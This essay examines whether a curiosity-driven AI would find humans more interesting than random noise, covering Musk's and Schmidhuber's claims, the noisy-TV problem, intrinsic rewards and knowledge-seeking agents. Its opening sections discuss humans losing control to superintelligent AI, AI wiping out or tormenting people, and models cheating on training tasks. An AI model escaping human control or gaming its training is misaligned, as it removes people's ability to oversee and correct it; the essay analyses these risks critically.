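# Would a novelty-seeking AI prefer random noise to human beings?

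## What is claimed about curious AI and humans?

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for learning something new. Since 2023, Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make very powerful AI safe, because an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would find humans interesting and so would not wipe them out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity for more than thirty years, has predicted that AIs smarter than people will be fascinated by people, at least for a while.

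Whether they are right depends on what a curious AI is rewarded for. Some curious programs are rewarded for being surprised, and these can get stuck watching a source of pure randomness, such as a television showing static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Other designs avoid this problem, but an AI built that way could still turn to mathematics, the chemistry of other planets, other AIs or its own simulations instead of people. Even an AI whose favourite subject was people would need some further reason to keep them alive and in good condition.

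### Musk's argument

In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He said such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). By July he had a company for the project, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and he gave a fuller version of the argument in a live audio talk on Twitter. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and that to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He reasoned that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably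 less interesting than humanity.

The longest statement came in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk for Collison's show, Cheeky Pint. Musk said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that nobody can do so without existing and being curious. He argued that an AI with that mission would therefore want the universe to contain more intelligence, of more kinds, for longer. It would also want humanity to continue, because it would be curious about where humanity will go. He said that he loves Mars but that it is "kind of boring" because it is a bunch of rocks, and that Earth is much more interesting.

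Musk said these were probabilities and did not promise that an AI would stick to its mission. He also said he expects people to lose control, because it would be foolish to assume that anyone could keep hold of silicon intelligence if there is a million times more of it than biological intelligence. In his picture, the AI's interest in people would have to protect them in place of human control.

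Patel thought rocks were too easy a comparison. He asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, and suggested that they were "not as interesting as the thing it [the AI] could turn us into". Musk granted that robots would do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but replied that interest needs scope as well as scale, and that many copies of the same robot add little. He argued that eliminating humanity would gain the AI a minuscule number of extra robots or solar cells, while losing it the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how humanity might have evolved.

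The stronger part of this reply is about how little the AI would give up by sparing humans. Earlier in the same conversation, Musk put the Earth's share of the Sun's energy at about half a billionth, so an AI already operating across the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. An AI that had not yet left would give up more, because its mines, factories and power plants would all be on the same planet as the people. The part about variety is weaker, because nothing forces the robots to be identical. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot and have the humans as well. The conversation then turned to who would be in control, and Musk never said why humans would still have anything special to offer alongside a million varieties of robot.

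In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pressed the same point and asked why, if the AI cares about variety, it wouldn't be enough to make the AIs different from each other. He argued that an AI that maximises something has to compare people with every potential alternative, including whatever else it could do with the energy. He also noted that Musk sometimes describes the AI's goal as understanding the universe and sometimes as observing interesting things. These goals can conflict, because an AI that wants to understand where humanity will go can settle the question most easily if humanity goes nowhere, and a simpler universe is easier to understand than a rich one.

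Patel also objected to the step from truth-seeking to caring about people. He said that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered real physics, so an AI could be rigorous about physics without holding any values that its makers would welcome. Musk answered that scientists stuck inside a system do not necessarily believe in it. That may be true of some of the scientists, but it doesn't refute Patel's point, because good physics shows little about a mind except that it tracks the truth about physics.

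Musk has since repeated the argument with small changes. He did so in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and released in October. In the Chinese translation in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he says that a curious AI would be willing to foster humanity to see what it eventually becomes, and that a future with humanity on several planets would be more interesting than a universe without people. He applies the same logic to the idea that the world is a simulation, saying that whoever runs the simulations would end the boring ones, so people should avoid being boring.

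A few answers later in that interview, though, he says that an AI vastly more intelligent than people would probably not care about them. He compares humans to chimpanzees, which people leave in the jungle without managing their lives. A news item on the interview, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reports both that the AI would have little interest in controlling people and that a curious AI would like to see them flourish. These ideas are only partly compatible, because fostering humanity to see how it turns out takes close attention, which most people don't give wild chimpanzees. Patel had already mentioned chimpanzees to Musk in February, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk replied that humans have set up protected zones and have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans,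 Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would certainly tell it to.

In a conversation that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, summarised in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk also suggested that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. The curiosity argument is more ambitious because it is meant to derive the survival of people from a goal that, unlike this one, does not mention them.

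### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber, who builds curious machines, told The Hindu in *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that he would be very surprised if no AI smarter than people appeared within a few decades. He said such AIs would not really rule anyone, but would be "super interested in us and their origins" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In a similar remark on the website organism.earth, he says that AI scientists, like human ones, want to know how they emerged from the odd collection of biological individuals that began civilisation some 13,000 years ago.

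Schmidhuber himself expects AIs' interest in humans to fade. He told The Hindu that in the long run, AIs will be much more interested in others of their kind. He expects them to emigrate to space for its resources, since it has a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, and to have very little to do with people. In an interview with the consultancy BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he leaves out the early fascination with humans altogether. He says most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can cooperate or compete with them. He gives politicians and frogs as examples, and expects superintelligent AIs to be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs for the same reason.

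Schmidhuber gives two reasons not to worry about AIs. He expects their curiosity to protect people for as long as they find people puzzling. After that, he expects them to lose interest in people, with distance and the lack of shared goals reducing the risk of conflict. This second reason doesn't depend on curiosity, so it applies equally to an AI that was never curious. But indifferent AIs might still wipe people out by accident, an objection he partly raises himself. Asked whether people could go extinct as the Neanderthals did, he said no, and pointed to the many frogs that live alongside much smarter humans. In the same answer, he acknowledged that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

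### What a machine could find interesting

Musk and Schmidhuber both use "interesting" as if its meaning were obvious. Applying the word to a machine requires an explicit definition, which machine learning has the terms to express.

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. Its designers usually train it with a reward, a number it receives as it acts, and training makes the kinds of action that led to high reward more frequent. In a video game, the reward might be the score. Intrinsic reward is reward that an agent computes from its own experience, for example from how surprised it was, instead of receiving it for completing a task. A thing is interesting to a curious agent to the extent that observing it or acting on it produces intrinsic reward. Whether a person is more interesting than a television can therefore differ between two agents with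 different intrinsic rewards, without either being mistaken.

To be surprised, an agent needs expectations, which come from its world model, the part that predicts what it will observe next. In the remarks on organism.earth, Schmidhuber, who says he used the term "world model" in 1990, describes one neural network that takes in video and other inputs and produces actions, and a second that learns to predict what those actions will lead to. The prediction error is the difference between what was predicted and what then happens.

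There is a standard unit for surprise. If the world model gave an observation the probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, an outcome with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. One bit is also the answer to a single yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a source is its average surprise for an observer who knows its probabilities:

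H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over everything the source might produce. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because heads is hardly news and tails is rare.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is to somebody who already knows it well. An agent that is still learning about the source has extra uncertainty, and most of the argument about curious AI depends on the difference between the two. Suppose an agent watches two coins. It knows that one is fair but knows nothing about the bias of the other, which lands heads nine times in ten. Before any toss, it gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so the first toss of either will surprise it by exactly 1 bit. After that, the average surprise differs between the coins. The table gives this average, in bits, for the agent's next toss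 of each coin.

| Tosses watched so far | Coin known to be fair | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 (the biased coin gave 9 heads) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 (the biased coin gave 90 heads) | 1.00 | 0.47 |

(The figures assume an agent that begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, such an agent gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).)

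Learning has reduced the agent's surprise at the biased coin by about half a bit per toss. The remaining 0.47 bits are the coin's entropy, which more observation can't reduce. The agent's surprise at the fair coin was entirely irreducible from the start. Variation that learning can't make predictable is noise. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the kind that learning removes epistemic.

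An agent that measures only surprise finds a fair coin and a biased coin equally surprising at the first toss. At the hundredth, it finds the fair coin twice as surprising, although it has learned nothing from that coin and all it can from the biased one. An agent that measures how much it learns would have preferred the biased coin early on, but by the hundredth toss it would have little reason to choose either.

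People are like the biased coin on a much larger scale. Much of what they do, such as their grammar or their commuting, becomes predictable with study, and some of it probably never will. A rock on Mars is closer to a coin with two heads, because little about it is surprising after a short look. Nearly every kind of curiosity would therefore favour people over a rock.

### The four steps from curiosity to survival

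Neither Musk nor Schmidhuber sets the argument out step by step. It needs four claims to get from a curious AI to living, thriving people, and any of them could fail while the others held. It also needs an AI whose ruling goal really is curiosity, which no company yet knows how to guarantee. When asked on Cheeky Pint how xAI would stop its models from cheating on their training tasks, Musk said its engineers were working on ways to look inside the AI's mind and trace where its thinking had gone wrong. The rest of the argument, set out below, assumes they succeed.

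1. *People are more interesting than noise.* For an agent that counts raw surprise this is false. Keys struck at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character, and ordinary human writing carries far less, because spelling and grammar make so much of it predictable. Musk's comparisons do not touch the problem, since planets and asteroids are not noise. Schmidhuber's idea of curiosity does. He told BCG that a curious agent invents experiments that lead to data about how the world works that it did not know before, and by that standard a fair coin soon has nothing to offer.

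2. *People are more interesting than everything else the AI could find or build.* This is where Patel and Mowshowitz attack. Musk's point about cost does soften the requirement, since an AI with the resources of a solar system could run a great many studies at once, and people would not have to come first among them. They would only have to be worth the little that they cost. Even so, the thing to compare them with is the best other use of the same planet, which might be a million kinds of robot, or minds designed to be more interesting than any human.

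3. *People stay interesting.* Schmidhuber predicts the opposite, with the fascination fading once the AIs understand life and civilisation. Musk is betting on change: humanity goes on evolving, so there is always a next chapter to wait for. Much depends on speed. If an AI learns to predict people faster than people come up with anything new, it ends up where the agent was after a hundred tosses of the biased coin.

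4. *An AI keeps what it finds interesting alive and well.* Musk's remark about lost information gives an AI some reason not to destroy its subject, and no reason to treat it kindly. Shin was reminded of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story from 1967 in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time in a world where an AI had optimised humanity to be as interesting as possible to itself. The essayist Scott Alexander has also criticised Musk's plan, as have Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone.

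## Why does an agent rewarded for surprise get stuck on noise?

The oldest way to make a program curious is to reward it for making bad predictions. The agent goes wherever its world model is still wrong, the model learns from what the agent sees there, and the agent moves on once the reward disappears. When the agent watches pure noise, the model stops improving while its predictions are still bad, so the reward continues and the agent has no reason to leave. We can estimate roughly how much less reward such an agent would get from people than from noise.

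### How the reward works

The agent repeats the same four steps throughout its training:

1. It takes an action, and its world model gives a probability to each thing it might observe next.
2. It observes what actually happens.
3. It takes the surprise of that observation as its reward, *r* = −log₂ *p*(observation).
4. It adjusts the world model to make the same observation less surprising next time, and adjusts its choice of actions to collect more reward.

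The last step trains the world model to remove surprise and the agent to find it. Where there is something to learn, this can work very well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. In many games the agents' scores went up, even though they received no reward for scoring points. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, so an agent looking for surprise learns to play well.

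A little algebra shows what goes wrong with noise. Suppose a source produces the observation *x* with true probability *q*(*x*), and the world model predicts it with probability *p*(*x*). The agent's average reward per observation is

−Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*) = H(*q*) + Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by the model's mistakes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Training can shrink the second term but not the first. If a source is perfectly predictable once the agent understands it, its entropy is zero, so the reward falls to zero as the agent learns. Noise has positive entropy, and the average reward never falls below it. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect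 model will seek out whatever has the highest entropy.

A generator produces one of 256 symbols at random, all equally likely. The best possible prediction gives each symbol a probability of 1/256, so each one carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprise. A tape repeats a fixed sequence of 1,000 symbols that were drawn the same way, so the first 1,000 symbols from either source give the agent 8,000 bits of reward. On the tape's second pass, an agent with a good memory soon recognises the sequence, and its reward drops to almost nothing. After a million symbols from each source, the tape has given the agent little more than 8,000 bits in total, and the generator has given it 8 million.

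Many programs use a cruder measure of surprise, the squared difference between the predicted image and the real one. The same thing happens, except that the variance of the source replaces its entropy. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is always grey (0.5), which is wrong by 0.5 every time.

A source does not have to be truly random to have this effect. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partly hidden environment can cause the same problem. Some of what a person does depends on thoughts the agent cannot observe, so that part will go on surprising it. People would therefore not become worthless to the agent, as the tape does, but they would have to compete with every other source of surprise.

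### From a warning in 1991 to a television in a maze

Researchers have known about this problem for almost as long as they have had curious programs. In a survey of his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) describes a system from 1990 whose reward was proportional to its world model's prediction errors. This was meant to make it "bored" with familiar situations so that it would turn to those it could not yet predict. But Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, warned that if an environment contains randomness, the agent will focus on the parts "which are inherently unpredictable". It will keep collecting reward there even though its world model cannot be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors.

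Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) made prediction error popular again as a reward with *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They thought they could keep the reward and filter out the noise. Their example was an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict the position of every leaf, so if it is rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, it will stay curious about the leaves forever. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict only what it could control or what could affect it.

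The method uses two networks. The first takes two successive images and infers which action the agent took between them. This requires information only about what the agent's actions change, so the network's internal summary of the scene should leave out the leaves. The second network predicts the next summary, and its error is the reward.

A filter like this can remove people as well as leaves. Pathak and colleagues' list of distractions includes television static, moving shadows, and other agents whose movements are hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals. They wanted to keep other agents that could affect the curious one, such as the driver of a nearby vehicle. But training doesn't push the first network to register anything that the agent's actions don't influence. The summary would probably leave out a person who walks past without reacting to the agent but keep one who answers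 when the agent speaks.

An agent rewarded for surprise would also get stuck on a television with a remote control. Burda, Pathak and colleagues had not seen their agents get stuck on noise in the video games, so they built a simulated maze of nine rooms to produce the problem. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned it a reward of 1. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

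The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel. They tested Pathak's learned summaries and summaries from a network with fixed random settings. The television drastically slowed learning with both, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The experiment measures how much a television distracts an agent with a goal. It doesn't show whether a purely curious agent would ever leave the television.

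The filter fails when the agent can change the channel with a remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the learned summaries as vulnerable to televisions whose noise depends on the agent's actions. The network has to register the change of channel because the agent caused it, but nobody can predict which channel comes next. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, treat a television that is always on and one that the agent switches on as two forms of the same problem. The second is more realistic for a powerful AI, since any computer with a random number generator can serve as the remote control.

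### Counting visits, and random network distillation

Some designers avoid predicting the future altogether and reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The simplest way is to count visits. If the agent has been in a situation *n* times, it gets a reward of 1/*n* or 1/√*n*. With the second formula, the hundredth visit brings a tenth of the reward of the first.

The reward then depends on what the program treats as the same situation. If it compares whole images, it will practically never see the same static twice, because even a patch of 200 random black or white pixels can show about 10⁶⁰ different patterns. So *n* will stay at 1 and the agent will get the full reward every time. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes the noisy-TV problem as a screen that shows unique images indefinitely and so keeps triggering the novelty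 reward. Pathak and colleagues had already criticized counting for the same reason.

A camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so counting also requires a way to recognise similar images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes one, called random network distillation, or RND. A neural network whose settings are random and never change turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same image, and the agent's reward is the second network's error. The error is small for images like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. RND did very well in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. An agent with no reward except RND consistently found more than half the rooms on the first level, and the best agent that also used the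 game's score often found 22 of the 24.

Burda and colleagues expected RND to avoid the noisy-TV problem because the second network only has to predict the first network's output for an image that has already appeared, not what the television will show next. That output is fixed for any given image, so the second network can in principle learn it.

In practice, the second network has to learn the first network's output from examples, and static provides a new example every time. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" considers the objection that the second network might learn to copy the first perfectly for every possible image, which would leave no reward for anything new. It answers with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which the error on one kind of digit stayed high until the network had trained on enough examples of it. RND relies on this gradual learning to detect novelty,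 but the same gradual learning can also keep the reward for static high for a long time.

Two recent experiments support this. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a square maze with four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The agent's observations included an added number that changed at random at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero in the other rooms. The paper compared two agents. One was trained with RND and PPO, a standard algorithm for learning from reward. The other was given a single goal and headed for places that its learned picture of the maze rated as similar to that goal.

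The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-seeking agent, even after it had found the goal. When the researchers divided everything the agents could observe into cells, the random number raised the total from 121 cells to 371. The RND agent visited 91% of the 371 cells and the goal-seeking agent 36%. In the same maze without the noise, the figures were 82% and 90%, so the RND agent explored a larger share than the goal-seeking agent only when the noise was present. The noise did little harm to performance on the task, lowering the success rate by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the goal-seeking agent. As in the television experiment, the RND agent was also rewarded for reaching the goal. Because the two agents were designed differently, part of the difference in time spent in the noisy room may have nothing to do with the noise.

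In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) ran a cleaner test, in which the agents had no goal besides curiosity. The agents explore a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. Every cell in the left half has its own fixed pattern, which the agent can learn, while the pixels in the right half change randomly on every visit. The table gives the results for several kinds of reward after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. An error of zero would mean the agent had learned every pattern in the left half perfectly.

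| Reward | Time in the learnable half (last 5,000 steps) | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| RND that receives the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| RND that receives only the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Visit counts for each position | 58.7% | 5.59 |

The agent with the prediction-error reward had almost stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000, even though 30% of its moves were random. At the end, its world model predicted the learnable patterns no better than an untrained one. Every agent started on the noisy side, which may have given the noise a small advantage, but the randomly moving agent still spent over 40% of its time on the learnable side.

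The two RND agents ran the same algorithm on different inputs. The one that received the pixels behaved almost exactly like the prediction-error agent. The one that received only its own position was not drawn to the noise, because it never saw any. Counting visits to each position avoided the pull of the noise in the same way. (Why the counting agent learned so badly is less clear. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time it wasted on noisy cells, but the randomly moving agent wasted more and ended with less than half the error.)

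Hiding the screen from the agent would not work for an AI that is meant to find people fascinating, because an agent that tracks only where it has been would treat a room the same whether or not a person was in it.

### People against a random generator

Nobody put a person in any of these mazes, but we can estimate how a person would compare. The estimate depends on how many bits of surprise per second someone still produces once the agent has learned everything it can about them.

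Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit for a reader who knows the language well, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They get similar figures for very different activities, from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 10 for professional players of the video game StarCraft. The highest figures in their survey, for reading and for recognising objects, are about 30 to 50 bits per second.

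A hardware random generator turns physical noise, such as tiny fluctuations in a circuit, into random numbers. Its output is unpredictable by design, so each bit it produces carries one bit of surprise. The table compares the typist with several random sources, the first three of which work at the typist's pace.

| Source | Surprise that learning can't remove (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Person typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
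| Random words from a list of 50,000, at 120 a minute | 31 |
| Random letters and spaces, 10 a second | 48 |
| Random symbols from a set of 256, 10 a second | 80 |
| Static on a black-and-white screen of 640 × 480 pixels, 25 images a second | 7.7 million |
| Hardware generator producing a million 8-bit symbols a second | 8 million |
| Random data over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second | 100 million |

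(The figure for the typist is from Zheng and Meister. The others are simple arithmetic: a word chosen at random from 50,000, for instance, carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.)

At the same typing speed, random noise produces three to eight times as much surprise as a person does. But a machine can generate noise much faster than a person types, and at ordinary electronic speeds noise produces about a million times as much.

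The figure of 10 bits per second counts only the choices that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that a blink between two keystrokes, a stray twitch or a slightly harder press on the same key adds nothing to the figure, because the text comes out the same. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". An agent rewarded for raw surprise would be rewarded for twitches as well as decisions, so it would get more than 10 bits per second from a person in full view, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

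However large that number is, it can't make people more surprising than noise in the long run. For any fixed set of possible observations, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. If a camera can register 256 shades of grey, no source can yield more than 8 bits per pixel once the agent has learned to predict it as well as possible, and ideal static yields exactly 8. A person in front of the same camera could match that only by looking like static. People can be more surprising for a while if the agent starts with confident, mistaken beliefs about them. An event it gave a one in a thousand chance carries about 10 bits when it happens. This advantage disappears as the agent learns and corrects its beliefs.

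The camera makes the problem worse by adding noise of its own. Hou and colleagues give sensor noise, the faint random grain in any camera's output, as an example of irreducible uncertainty. If a camera with a million pixels takes 25 images a second, and the grain adds only one unpredictable bit per pixel in each image, the agent gets 25 million bits of surprise per second wherever it points the camera. A person in the picture adds 10 bits for what they choose to do, plus the bits from their twitches, so the agent could find a person and a blank wall almost equally interesting. Something like this may already happen in simple games. When Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for errors in predicting raw pixels, the agents did badly in every game in the comparison, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors.

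Designing the agent to attend to things like words and decisions instead of raw pixels would greatly reduce the advantage of noise, but would not reverse it. The agent would recognise static as static and ignore the differences between one screenful and the next, which would solve the problem of static and sensor grain. Words and decisions can also be random, though. The television in the maze switched between whole channels, and the list of random words in the table scores three times as high as the typist without any pixel noise. An agent with this reward would therefore rather listen to a machine reading out random words from a dictionary than to a conversation.

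Musk's argument is about all of humanity, but counting everyone instead of one typist changes little. Eight billion people at 10 bits per second each produce 80 billion bits per second. Random data sent over 800 home internet connections would match that.

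## Does rewarding information gain remove the pull of noise?

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching noise because surprise comes both from what the agent has yet to learn and from what nobody could predict. Information gain rewards only learning, measured by how much an observation narrows down which hypothesis about the world is true. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair narrows down nothing. In theory, this removes the pull of noise as long as one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. But the agents in the theory can't run on any real computer, and agents that use approximate methods can still be drawn to noise.

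### Three knowledge-seeking agents

Researchers call the idealised versions knowledge-seeking agents. Orseau (2011) introduced the first in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Its only goal was to explore its world completely, without a teacher or any outside reward. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Orseau in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He said the agent worked only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In other worlds, it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that its successor, designed for worlds that contain chance, does not treat noise as information.

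These agents all reason in the same way. Each starts with a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) gives a probability ν(*e*) to every observation *e* that could follow the agent's next action. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight *w*(ν), which is how probable it considers that hypothesis. Its overall prediction is the weighted average of all of them, called the Bayesian mixture:

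ξ(*e*) = Σ *w*(ν) ν(*e*)

When the agent observes *e*, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*), where ξ is the mixture. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave *e* a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

The agents differ only in their rewards. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with software that runs them in a web browser, compared three:

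- The Square agent receives −ξ(*e*), which lies between −1 for a certainty and 0 for something it considered impossible.
- The Shannon agent receives −log₂ ξ(*e*), which is simply its surprise.
- The Kullback–Leibler agent receives the entropy of its weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards.

The Square and Shannon agents both look for observations they considered improbable. A generator with 256 equally likely symbols, for example, gives the Square agent −1/256 every time, which is almost the maximum. These rewards work well in a deterministic world, where any surprise means there is something to learn. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward depends on whether its beliefs have become more certain, and an improbable observation doesn't necessarily make them so.

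### Why known noise earns nothing

The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will observe, so it goes by the gain it expects:

Σₑ ξ(*e*) [Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w* | *e*)]

Here Σₑ adds over the possible observations, Ent(*w*) is the entropy of the weights now, and Ent(*w* | *e*) is their entropy after the agent has observed *e*. Aslanides gives the full derivation, which comes down to three steps (Σᵥ adds over the hypotheses):

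1. Write out both entropies: Σₑ ξ(*e*) Σᵥ [*w*(ν | *e*) log₂ *w*(ν | *e*) − *w*(ν) log₂ *w*(ν)].
2. The updating rule means that ξ(*e*) *w*(ν | *e*) = *w*(ν) ν(*e*), and the probabilities in each hypothesis add up to 1. The expression becomes Σᵥ *w*(ν) Σₑ ν(*e*) log₂ [*w*(ν | *e*) / *w*(ν)].
3. By the same rule, *w*(ν | *e*) / *w*(ν) = ν(*e*) / ξ(*e*). Substituting this gives Σᵥ *w*(ν) Σₑ ν(*e*) log₂ [ν(*e*) / ξ(*e*)].

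The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one hypothesis and the mixture, so

expected information gain = Σᵥ *w*(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

The agent therefore expects to learn something only where its hypotheses make different predictions. If every hypothesis that still has any weight gives the same probabilities for a source, then the mixture gives those probabilities too, so each divergence is zero and so is the expected gain. The hypotheses can differ about everything else, as long as they give the same probabilities for the noise.

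Splitting the logarithm gives a second form of the same quantity:

expected information gain = Ent(ξ) − Σᵥ *w*(ν) Ent(ν)

The first term is the Shannon agent's expected reward. The second is the surprise the agent would still expect if it knew which hypothesis was true. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is thus the Shannon agent's reward minus the noise.

### Two coins with the same entropy

Suppose the agent knows that one coin is fair. A second coin has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of landing heads, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Before the first toss, it therefore gives the second coin a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of landing heads. The first toss of either coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so the Shannon agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

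For the fair coin, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second coin, each hypothesis has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the first toss lands heads, the weight of the heads-biased hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The table covers ten tosses of the second coin, averaged over all possible outcomes. For the fair coin, every row would show a surprise of 1 bit and a gain of zero.

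| Toss of the second coin | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | Total expected gain so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2nd | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| 3rd | 0.589 | 0.120 | 0.862 |
| 5th | 0.504 | 0.035 | 0.957 |
| 10th | 0.471 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

The total can never exceed 1 bit, because two equally likely hypotheses amount to 1 bit of uncertainty and the agent can't remove more uncertainty than it had. In general, the gains add up to the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs minus the entropy of its present ones, so the initial entropy is an upper limit. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this limit as the upper bound on rewards in the agent's planner. The limit is useful only if the initial entropy is finite, and it may be infinite for an agent with infinitely many hypotheses.

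A single observation can also make the agent less certain, even though its expected information gain is never negative. If the second coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back at even odds and has lost the 0.531 bits it gained from the first toss.

The same limit applies to studying people. An agent that started with a billion equally likely hypotheses about a person could gain at most about 30 bits by finding out which was true, however long it watched them. A realistic list would be far longer, but if it were finite, the agent would eventually run out of things to learn.

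### The experiment with a noisy tile

Aslanides put the three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. In one experiment, a tile next to the starting point produced random observations. These came from such a large set that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring to watch the tile. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally. Since Aslanides designed the tile to trap the first two agents, the result mostly confirms that the software behaves as the equations predict.

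In a second experiment, which had no special trap, the maze contained a dispenser, a tile that pays out with probability 3/4 while an agent stands on it. The knowledge-seeking agents do not value the payouts themselves, but they can observe them. Aslanides tested the agents with two kinds of starting knowledge. In one version, they knew the map and only had to find out which tile was the dispenser, so there were at most 100 hypotheses and at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits of information to gain. In the other, they had to learn about every tile separately. The table gives the share of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

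| Agent | Map known, dispenser's location unknown | Each tile learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

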